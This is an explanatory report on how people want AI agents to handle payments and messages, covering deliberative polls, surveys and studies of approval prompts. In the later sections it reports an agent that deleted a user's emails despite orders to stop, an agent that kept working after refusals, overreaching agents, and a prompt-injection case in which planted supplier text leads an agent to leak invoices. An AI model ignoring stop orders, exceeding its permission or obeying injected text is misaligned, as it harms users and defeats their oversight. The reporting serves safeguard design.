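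The organisers argue that companies should give these views more weight than ordinary poll answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* contrasts considered feedback with "a knee-jerk reaction". Participants must weigh options with drawbacks, and they hear from people in different circumstances. For example, someone who wants an agent to handle all their bills may not have thought about a relative who shares the account. The lab also expected the forum to help companies foresee what users want, build trust and develop common standards.

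Earlier polls support part of this case. In the Norwegian poll, people discussed the use of AI in placing refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and deciding on parole. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants became more supportive of AI in these decisions once they knew more about them. The poll had a control group, so a general shift in public opinion does not fully explain the change. The same page describes a 2023 forum on chatbots with 1,545 people in four countries, where the attitudes of AI users and non-users moved closer together. If information changes opinion this much, a quick poll on an unfamiliar technology is a poor way to learn what people would want if they understood it.

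The participants' opinions show what the public might think if it had deliberated too, but companies will sell agents to people who have not read a balanced briefing or questioned a panel. Even if participants accept an agent that handles medical bills with a final check, these customers may be alarmed to find it doing so.

For defaults, though, the hypothetical, informed public may be the right one to consult. People who leave the settings alone rely on someone else to have thought about them, much as patients rely on a hospital's standard procedures. A default based on what people choose after hearing the arguments has a better claim to represent them than one based on a first impression or on what raises sales. The first screen should still explain the default clearly, because new customers won't have heard those arguments.

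Two surveys around a short event cannot establish Stanford's further claim that the method can yield "durable steers" for a fast-changing field. The lab would need to survey the same people again months later, preferably after some of them had used an agent.

### A safeguard without a price

Almost anyone will support a safeguard that seems to have no drawbacks. The participants did hear about drawbacks, since the method presents them with each option, but reading that approval prompts slow an agent down is different from having to answer twenty of them in a day.

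Yan's experiment suggests how a survey question could state the time that approval takes and the errors it misses. At the pace of those participants, twenty prompts a day would take 2 minutes and 40 seconds. A survey could ask whether people would spend that time every day on a check that misses four in ten unwanted actions, and whether they would prefer a spending cap that they set once. People might still favour approval, particularly for large payments. A company could also learn from their answers where to stop asking for approval, which it can't learn from a general wish for safeguards.

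This weakens some uses of the finding more than others. Participants asked for approval before the agent finalises an important action, which could mean one prompt in an errand. For a $500 payment, that prompt is worth the interruption under almost any reasonable assumptions. The finding gives much less support to a company that has its agent interrupt users at every step and says the public requested this.

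### Sample size and missing comparisons

A sample of 503 people would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, if it were a simple random sample. Neither summary gives the split between the countries, but with about 250 people in each, the margin for each country would be about 6 points, and a difference between them would have to reach almost 9 points to stand out clearly from chance. The results can still show broad preferences, but they are too imprecise for a company to choose between, say, a $50 and a $75 approval threshold for each country.

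Discussion also makes the answers less independent. One persuasive speaker can sway a whole room, so ten people from that room provide less information than ten strangers. With ten people per room and an illustrative correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same room, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, and the margin for each country would rise from 6.2 points to 7.4. Mixing people into new rooms for the second session would reduce the effect.

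The people missing from a sample can matter more than its size. The forum used English and Hindi, which excluded Indians who speak neither. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that online events can also shut out people who have little experience with technology or no quiet place to talk. Participants also drop out. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes an earlier Deliberative Poll in which 1,068 people answered the first survey and 271 completed the final one after deliberating. If those who stay are more comfortable with technology, their support for agents will overstate the public's. Weighting the answers by age or education only partly corrects this.

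Neither summary of the agents forum mentions a control group. Without one, it is harder to show that deliberation changed participants' minds, though this matters less for what they thought at the end. In the same month, the lab held a companion forum on AI glasses and other wearables in the same two countries, with a control group in each that took only the surveys. That forum had 319 participants in the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) and 261 in India (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

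A joint summary can leave out differences between countries, as the wearables forum shows. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants in both countries strongly supported user control over data but differed over government and institutional oversight. According to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, US participants wanted workplaces and schools to decide how people may use AI glasses there, while Indian participants also strongly supported a role for government. The published findings on agents report agreement on cultural tailoring and mention no such division. Participants in the two countries may have agreed about agents, or a summary of a few paragraphs may have left out their differences.

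### Opinions formed before the products arrived

The participants were mostly judging products they had not used, and few can have spent months with an agent that bought things and sent messages for them. The summaries do not include the number who had tried an agent, but OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and Booking.com's Lola all came out about ten months after the forum. Earlier agents such as Operator reached far fewer people.

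Experience could move opinion in either direction. A user whose agent has bought the right groceries fifty times may resent being asked for approval again, while someone charged $31 for eggs may want to be asked more often. Experience may also change which controls people ask for. The forum's summaries single out final approval, but most of the people who worked through tasks in Zhou and colleagues' experiment preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end. The two results don't contradict each other, since the forum may never have offered that choice, but they suggest that people discover some preferences only by using the product.

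Taking part in a forum can change how much experience people have with AI. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that at an earlier forum, the share of participants in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. This change makes participants less like the wider public by the time they answer the second survey.

Siu announced a second industry-wide forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions, but no results were public by early December. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, the page for a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum. A second forum that repeated some of the 2025 questions and recorded who had used an agent since then could show whether people still want the final say after a year in which agents began to spend real money.

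## What surveys say about which tasks people will hand over

Ordinary surveys provide some of the percentages missing from the forum's published summaries, although their respondents received no briefing and had no chance to question experts. Across these surveys, people are more willing to let an agent search and compare than to let it pay. The share who would let it pay varies from survey to survey, mostly because pollsters ask the question in different ways.

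### How much of a task people want done

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) compares the widest range of tasks. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. Each participant rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which produced 2,601 ratings. For the main question, participants were told to suppose that an AI system could do the whole task, and they chose how much of it they would want the system to do, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

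| Area of life | Mean wish for automation | One of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting emails |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Adjusting lights and heating |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Keeping track of medication |
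| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting stories or articles |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal |

Apart from mental health, the areas are within half a point of each other. Answers varied far more within each area than between areas. Of all ratings, 16% were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount". These are shares of ratings, not people, since one person may want an agent to do all of their translating and none of their journaling.

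People can also disagree widely about a task whose average rating is moderate. Personal finance is in the middle of the table, but 17.0% of its ratings were for handing over the entire task and 18.7% were for handing over none of it. A company that chose a moderate default for financial tasks would disappoint both groups.

The finance scenarios covered financial statements, combined accounts, subscriptions, budgets and credit scores, but not purchases or transfers. The travel scenarios included booking as well as packing lists and restaurant suggestions. Each scenario got only about 58 ratings, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare single tasks reliably. We therefore can't tell from the 2.40 for travel how many people would let an agent pay the $85 in the flight errand.

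People offered a median of $10 for this help as a one-time service and $5 a month as a subscription, and about three in ten offers were zero. For travel, where the wish for automation was strongest, the medians were lower, at $5 and $3.

### Trust, and a null result on privacy

Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to find which attitudes went with wanting more automation. A regression estimates how much one answer changes, on average, with another while the other measured factors stay the same. Theirs also accounted for each person giving nine ratings.

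Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.473 points more automation. Someone who trusted the agent "a lot" rather than "a little" would on average want nearly one step more, such as "a lot" of the task instead of "a moderate amount". People also wanted more automation if they were happy for the AI to take the lead (0.200 per point), had used AI for that task before (0.164) or expected to save money (0.074 per point). Those who feared that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted somewhat less (−0.077 per point).

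The link between trust and delegation doesn't show that trust causes people to delegate, because someone who hates preparing expense claims may be inclined to believe that an agent can do them reliably. It also doesn't show that the trust is deserved, since a reassuring advertisement could raise trust without making the agent any better at booking flights.

The study was precise enough to rule out a large average link between privacy concern and the wish for automation among people who gave similar answers to the other questions. The coefficient for privacy concern was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043. "Not at all concerned" and "extremely concerned" are four points apart, so even a coefficient at the upper end of that interval would mean a difference of only about 0.17 points in the wish for automation.

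But one of those other questions was about trust, and people who worry about their data may trust the agent less as a result. If, for illustration, each extra point of privacy concern lowered trust by 0.3 points, the wish for automation would fall by 0.3 × 0.473, or 0.14 points. The privacy coefficient would include none of this fall, because a regression that holds trust constant compares only people who trust the agent equally.

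The regression also removed average differences between areas of life. People wanted automation least for mental health, which tied with personal finance for the highest privacy concern, at 3.32 out of 5. If privacy is part of the reason people keep agents away from their mental health, the coefficient would mostly not reflect that. Privacy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because people were equally concerned about it in personal finance but wanted automation there much more.

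The results also reflect who took part. All participants had used AI, 62% had a positive view of it, and over half used a language model at least daily. People who had avoided AI entirely because of privacy worries could not take part.

Most importantly, the question was about how much of a task people would hand over, not how much data. A traveller may want an agent to handle an entire rebooking but object to it reading medical letters along the way. The two privacy questions were about sharing data with third parties and inferring sensitive information, so they did not cover a message telling the traveller's sister about a blood test. When researchers ask directly about access, few people agree to all of it. In research for Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, 13% of consumers were willing to give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data.

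### Doing the work and having the last word

Wheeler and colleagues argue that delegation has four parts, which a question about "how much" automation runs together:

- **Execution** is how much of the work the AI does.
- **Collaboration** is how far the person stays involved along the way.
- **Leadership** is how much the AI directs the activity.
- **Authority** is whether the person can approve, review or override important actions.

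In the flight errand, the agent could carry out every step and still leave the traveller with authority over the $85 payment. It could also lead by recommending the 9:40 flight, or follow by showing every Friday flight and waiting for the traveller to choose.

The survey measured the first three with rating scales. For collaboration, participants rated how much the task would *need*, not how much they would like. Information about authority came from the written answers, in which people who wanted at least some automation described how the AI should do the task. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming".

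People asked for help or guidance in 66.2% of the 2,156 usable answers, asked the AI to carry out the task in 48.0%, and asked for both in 25.6%. The mix depended on the task. People asked the AI to act in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, while they asked for support in 91.9% of those about emotional distress.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while people kept oversight or the final decision. The mixture of help and action in the answers supports the first half of that conclusion, but the second half has less support, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept approval, review or a final choice for the user. The people who gave the other 91.2% may still not want an agent to spend freely, since people describing an ideal assistant may not think about checkout. Surveys that mention approval get a very different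 result.

### Eight in ten would rather be asked

The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed people around the world in August 2025, in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, around eight in ten preferred an agent that asks before acting, even if it is slower. Among people who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes an error. Three-quarters said automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important.

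The result on asking is the most useful of these for product design because the question included a drawback, but "slower" is vague. It could mean eight seconds at the checkout or an afternoon's delay because the user was in a meeting and missed a cheap fare. The questions about human backup and refunds stated no drawback, although a company would have to pay for both and might pass the expense on to users. The 94% also describes only daily work users, who have more experience of AI errors than most people.

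Each Global Dialogues round takes about half an hour online. Participants write answers in one of seven languages and vote on one another's statements, according to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), which was written for Prolific, the company that recruits the participants. Prolific sets quotas by region, so if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should come from there. In regions where participants are scarce, Prolific takes the first people to sign up from any country.

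The Collective Intelligence Project describes its survey sample as stratified and representative. Hadfield and Konya (2026) are more critical in *The Global Representativeness Index*, although Hadfield works for the project. They report that round six had 1,037 participants from about 60 countries. The sample matches the world's population well by gender and fairly well by continent, but poorly when country, gender and age are combined. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but a few people then have a large influence on the results, which makes the estimates noisier. After that correction, round six gives estimates about as precise as those from a random sample of 202 people.

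For a result of 80%, this widens the margin of error from about 2.4 percentage points to 5.5. Eight in ten is still a clear majority, but there is far too little data to set a default for each country. Weighting also can't recover the views of groups the survey missed completely, and Hadfield and Konya found that rural people were badly underrepresented.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* links to a public dataset for the whole series, but the project's summary does not include the wording of the questions or results for each country. Outside researchers could use the dataset to check whether people who want an agent to ask permission before making a bank transfer also want it to ask before changing the family calendar, since the published "eight in ten" figure covers both.

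The result fits the Stanford forum's finding that people were more open to autonomous agents if they kept final approval. But the two findings are not independent, because CIP developed this round in close partnership with the forum, and the round's results informed the forum's work.

People may also prefer an agent that asks first without wanting to use an agent at all. Someone who would never let software book a holiday can still say that an agent that asks is better than one that doesn't.

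### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Several companies have asked Americans whether they would let an agent buy things. Visa and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 US adults in January and February 2026, according to Chain Store Age's *Visa*. HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity company, asked more than 2,400 people about travel in February, according to PPC Land (2026). PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,299 adults in late 2025.

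Visa, HUMAN Security and PYMNTS all have an interest in the survey results. Visa makes money when people pay by card, and it wants agents to pay through its network. HUMAN Security sells a product that classifies the AI agents visiting a website by type and trust level, so public unease helps its sales. PYMNTS publishes research for the payments industry, and Visa published PYMNTS Intelligence's *The AI-Powered Shopper Has Arrived* (2026).

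| Survey | What the agent would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Compare prices | 58% comfortable |
| Visa | Complete a purchase | 38% comfortable |
| Visa | Spend without limits | 27% comfortable |
| HUMAN Security | Book travel, with final approval before payment | 43% comfortable |
| HUMAN Security | Book travel within a set budget, without asking each time | 12% comfortable |
| PYMNTS | Make both routine and large purchases | 49% of interested consumers would delegate |

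The PYMNTS figure looks the most favourable partly because it leaves out people with no interest in agents. In that survey, 54% to 71% of adults were at least somewhat interested, depending on the task. If about 70% of adults are interested, then 49% of that group is 34% of all adults, close to Visa's 38%.

The answers on spending without approval are harder to reconcile. In Visa's survey, 27% of people accepted unlimited spending, while in HUMAN Security's, 12% accepted bookings within a budget. The gap may arise because a trip costs more than most purchases and because HUMAN Security's question stated that the agent would not ask each time. The samples may also differ. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how many customers would turn off approval prompts.

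HUMAN Security's survey also shows that asking for approval doesn't win everyone over. Even with a final check before payment, fewer than half of respondents (43%) said they were comfortable. Only 18% trusted AI to handle their payment details securely, and an approval prompt does not address that concern.

Wording may also explain why two surveys differ on health. Health and wellness drew the most interest of any task in the PYMNTS survey, at 71%, while physical health ranked seventh of nine in Wheeler and colleagues' study. Someone who wants an agent to do "a little" of a task would probably count as interested in the first survey but lower the average in the second. Wheeler and colleagues' scenarios also included possible explanations for symptoms, where a mistake matters more than in planning a workout.

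### A budget does not replace approval

Most people in these surveys would not be satisfied with a spending cap that they set once, although the earlier cost calculation favored one over a prompt for every small purchase. Six in ten of Visa's respondents would not let AI spend *any* amount without approval. In HUMAN Security's survey, 82% were uncomfortable with automatic booking even within a budget and preferences they had set. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of the consumers surveyed were uncomfortable with an agent paying on its own, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance.

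People may say they want prompts because they picture a single purchase, for which one prompt is no trouble. Or they may value making the decision themselves, beyond any money a prompt saves, which the cost calculation leaves out. If the first explanation is right, many people will turn prompts off after months of accurate purchases, whereas if the second is right, people will keep wanting them. How people respond to actual prompts is better evidence than another survey.

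Fear of loss probably contributes as well. Forrester found that loss of control and liability for errors were among people's main concerns. Deloitte found that 83% of bank customers would feel anxious about an agent that acted on their finances without approval. Both firms sell advice to companies, which need it more if customers are nervous. The FCA doesn't sell such advice, and its research also found that willingness falls as the AI's autonomy increases. That makes the direction of the result more believable than any one percentage.

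The sponsors' interests matter more when surveys ask whom people trust to provide an agent. In Visa's survey, 36% trusted AI backed by a bank, 35% trusted AI enabled by a payment network and 28% trusted an independent agent. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 2,000, and it favors Visa, which is a payment network. PYMNTS Intelligence likewise found that people who shop without AI trusted banks and card networks far more than AI platforms. Forrester, however, found low trust whichever company provided the agent, and even in Visa's survey nearly two-thirds of people did not say they trusted AI backed by a bank.

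If an AI error costs money or disrupts a trip, 40% of HUMAN Security's respondents would hold the company that built the tool responsible and 20% would blame the user. Most participants in the sixth Global Dialogues round also held the builders mainly responsible. Having users click "approve" may therefore shift less of the public's blame away from a company than it would hope.

### What people bought through agents in late 2026

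Very few people use agents to pay so far. In November 2026, more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*).

Other figures from the same week sound much larger because they measure something else. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% in a year. That figure counts visits, including those by people who follow a chatbot's link and then pay by hand rather than using agent checkout. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) cites figures from Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, showing that about 20% of shoppers turned to AI first that week and that sales grew 69% faster at brands that run their own AI shopping agents than at traditional retailers.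 Those agents belong to the shops rather than to shoppers, and the retailers that adopt them may have been growing faster anyway.

Self-reports are also much higher than the order data. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits*, by the consultancy EY, reports that 10% of people in its global survey said they had used AI agents to buy products. If each of them made just one such purchase in six months, the average person would have to place 615 orders in that time for agents to account for only one order in 6,150. The surveys cover different countries and periods, and shops may fail to recognise some agents, but a gap this wide suggests that many people counted purchases they had completed themselves after asking a chatbot for advice.

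The low number of orders does not refute Visa's 38%, because someone can be comfortable with an agent that buys and not have one. By Black Friday, ChatGPT Wallet had been available for two weeks, and only to US subscribers of an expensive plan. Some shops also block agents outright. The order data don't show whether people refused agent checkout or never had the option.

People who use AI tend to be more willing to let it act. HUMAN Security found that 34% of very frequent travellers, who also use AI more for planning, would press a button that let AI book for them. But enthusiasts are likely to be the first to try a new product, so this doesn't prove that experience with AI will make everyone else more willing.

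The totals could change quickly because they depend on a few products. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) cites data from Forter, a fraud-prevention company, in which Meta's Muse placed 53% of all orders by AI agents. Muse had been available in the United States for less than three months. In that data, Meta's rules for when users must approve a payment affected more purchases than all its competitors' rules combined.

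## Asking the user before an action

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026. A prompt protects the user only if the software shows it, the prompt contains the facts that matter, and the user reads it.

### What a prompt consists of

The simplest trigger for asking the user is the type of action. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and a shopping agent could ask before every payment. Amounts and recipients also make good triggers because ordinary software can check them. For example, the agent in the flight errand might pause for any charge over $50 or any message to a new number.

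Detecting an action that doesn't fit the task takes more judgement, but such mismatches matter a great deal to users. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 67.3% were less likely to allow an action that did not match the task they had given.

The prompt then has to show what will happen. For a payment, this means the payee, the amount, what is being bought and whether the user can get the money back. For a message, it means the recipient, the full text and any attachment. In 31 of the 290 user reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A shopper would face the same problem if a prompt showed only that the agent was about to click "Confirm".

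Even when the agent shows full details of an action, the user may miss a problem that lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse. In the flight errand, the agent might copy Friday's calendar, including the blood test, into a file called "itinerary" and ask to send it to the sister.

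Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer judged 12 requests from a simulated agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
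| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

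The fuller prompts also took more time and effort. The last version took 17 seconds longer than the first, which comes to about 9 cents at $20 an hour. If the results carry over to errands and 1% of actions are unwanted, the extra time is worth it when a mistake would cost more than about $30, so it would be justified for the $85 fare difference but not for a $12 lunch.

When coding agents ask for permission, they commonly let users allow an action once, always allow it or refuse. "Always allow" ends the interruptions, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that these clicks keep widening what an agent may do, and that products have no good way to narrow it again. The click may not express trust either, since 13 of the 16 agent users in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

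A refusal can be ambiguous. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. If the traveller refuses the $85 payment, the agent might look for a cheaper Friday flight, or it might spend airline points that the traveller was saving. The study recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

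The company also has to decide whether the agent should wait, give up or go ahead if the user doesn't answer. When Claude Code runs where it cannot ask the user, it ends the run after its automated review has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. Stopping is the safe choice for a payment, but a flight may sell out while the traveller is in a meeting. An agent that goes ahead without an answer is acting without approval, so this makes sense only for actions that the user can easily undo.

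If the traveller takes an hour to approve the $85 payment and the price has risen to $140 by then, the approval should not cover the new price. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again whenever the details change after the user has reviewed them.

### Instructions and enforced limits

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email and calendar. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages in bulk. At 6:01 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Her post about the incident drew close to 10 million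 views, according to Fortune (2026).

The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost. Compaction condenses the earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Even if she is wrong about the cause, her only protection was a sentence in the model's input, which the model could lose or ignore.

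Her orders to stop were also just text for the model to process, and the apology that followed was just text too. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that OpenClaw admitted violating her instruction and promised not to do it again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes written policies that rely on the model's compliance as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

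An enforced limit works outside the model. For example, software between the agent and the email account could hold every deletion until the user clicks "allow". Compaction could not remove this limit, because the limit is not part of the conversation. Yue could also have let the agent read messages but not delete them, which would have been enough for a task that required only suggestions.

Enforced limits can also fail. Blocking an email service's delete function does not help if the agent can delete emails with a general command. The software also has to recognise which actions need approval, and someone has to read the approval prompt.

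Shoppers may find it hard to tell whether software enforces their request to be asked first or the model has only been told about it. A user who types "always check with me before paying" has given the model an instruction. A switch on a settings page may work the same way, if the company passes the setting to the model as text instead of having software enforce it.

### Approving the end result, a plan or every step

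A company can ask the user to approve a plan at the start, approve every step, or give one approval at the end. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared different kinds of user involvement among 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight, paying off a credit card, exchanging currency and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and its tools were simulated, so no real money was at risk.

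The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. One group of users could edit the plan. A second could check each action and approve, correct or replace it. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

People who could edit the agent's plans were no better at judging which plans to trust than people who could not. Among those who could not edit them, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one.

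Editing the agent's plan helped with one task and hurt another. In the currency task, the plan put two trades into one step, so the agent always missed one. Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the plan for setting alarms was already correct, and editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% among people who did not also check the actions.

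Checking each action clearly improved results on only one task, the trip to Japan. The agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and checking raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. On the flight booking, the agent succeeded 98% of the time when it worked alone and 90% to 92% when users were involved in any way, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over all six tasks, people who could edit the plan and check the actions got 56% right, compared with 54% for those who could do neither. Doing both took more mental effort.

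GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these success rates are a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The result on trust is more likely to still apply, because it concerns how people read a plausible plan. Better agents will make fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to see.

People appear to engage more with plans than with individual prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. The higher rate shows that users pay attention to plans, but not necessarily that they judge them well, since a developer who prefers a different design may reject a sound plan.

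When the user approves only the end result, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, checks along the way cut completion time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early. They made almost no difference for mistakes in the middle and added 4.5% to the time for late ones. The agent made a mistake in six of each participant's seven trials, so checks would save less time with a more reliable agent. But the model used to place the checks included only time and left out money lost on a wrong purchase, which can justify a prompt even when the agent rarely errs.

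For the flight errand, approving a plan would let the traveller correct the date or the budget before the agent starts, but not check the final price. Approving every step would require at least seven prompts, four of them for steps that only look something up. A review at the end would come after the agent had paid and texted the sister. A prompt just before the booking change avoids most of these problems if it also shows the planned message.

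### Approval fatigue

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its engineers reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August the company put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

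In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue would produce that decline, but fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command near the start. Some may have already been in the habit of clicking "allow" in their own work. Others may have cared less because their own files weren't at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to publish these results, since it was making automated review the default in place of prompts.

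In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. The sample was not random, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

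Many users turn permission prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A company that adds prompts for safety may therefore still have users who don't see them.

### How far the coding evidence applies to shoppers

In October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps, although the figures it had published came from Claude Code. The differences between coding and shopping don't all favor the same approach. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while the flight errand needs only one or two. Most people can judge an $85 fare more easily than a shell command. But programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, and they know more about their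 tools than most shoppers know about an agent.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58.9% of respondents also said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information. Consumer agents depend on this access. For example, an agent that couldn't search a traveller's email would not find their booking.

Yan studied people outside the software industry. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, an overreach few would regret. Approval of the other six overreaching actions averaged 32%. About a third of participants let the agent buy a $25 lounge pass, and similar shares let it read bank transactions or private messages.

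Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because they saw overreach so often. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. People who rarely see a bad request have little reason to keep looking for one. A shopper whose agent overreaches once in a hundred purchases is closer to the testers in this respect, and may catch less of it than Yan's results suggest.

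*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent than when working alone. Yet supervisors said in 66% of their answers that they had not noticed the manipulation, compared with 59% for people working alone. The researchers found that supervisors concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. In the flight errand, a traveller who checks the fare in the prompt may never see a cheaper fare that the agent skipped.

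### Whether prompts are worth keeping, and how to improve them

Prompts are worth keeping partly because the user's request leaves some questions unanswered. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that even a perfect model cannot supply information that only the user has, such as whether the sister may know about the blood test. Prompts also give people the final say, which participants in the 2025 forum asked for and some participants in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted even when the agent did most of the work.

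Approval prompts can make people feel safer than they are. Yan compared approval of every action with automated review and with standing rules. Participants reported high control under all three, although the three methods blocked different amounts of overreach. A company could cite its prompts and satisfied users as evidence of safety even if the prompts missed much of the overreach.

The most common proposal is to save prompts for actions with serious consequences. This should reduce fatigue, but people do not necessarily read the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's study, participants with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and approved a larger share of the overreaching requests they saw, though the two groups did not see the same mix of requests.

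An agent can also interrupt the user less often by asking about related actions together. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each check along the way took 38% less time than a check of the whole task at the end, which suggests that small groups are easier to review than large ones. It would make sense to ask about the payment and the text to the sister together, because the traveller could compare the flight time with the message. The prompt should still let the traveller approve the payment and edit the text.

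An approval can cover similar actions later. The prototype in *Options, Not Clicks* lets users approve actions within a boundary and does not ask again while the agent stays inside it. A traveller could allow messages to their sister about a trip without allowing messages to everyone. The prototype reduced unnecessary prompts in a test with 16 people, but that group is too small to show how well such boundaries would work over months of shopping.

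Delaying large actions could give users time to notice mistakes. After the user approves a $2,000 transfer, for example, the agent could hold it for an hour so the user can still cancel. Yan proposed a similar pause, a countdown for reversible actions, but did not test it, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tried delays. A delay would suit a transfer to a new payee better than booking a flight with two seats left, since the traveller could lose the seat while the agent waits.

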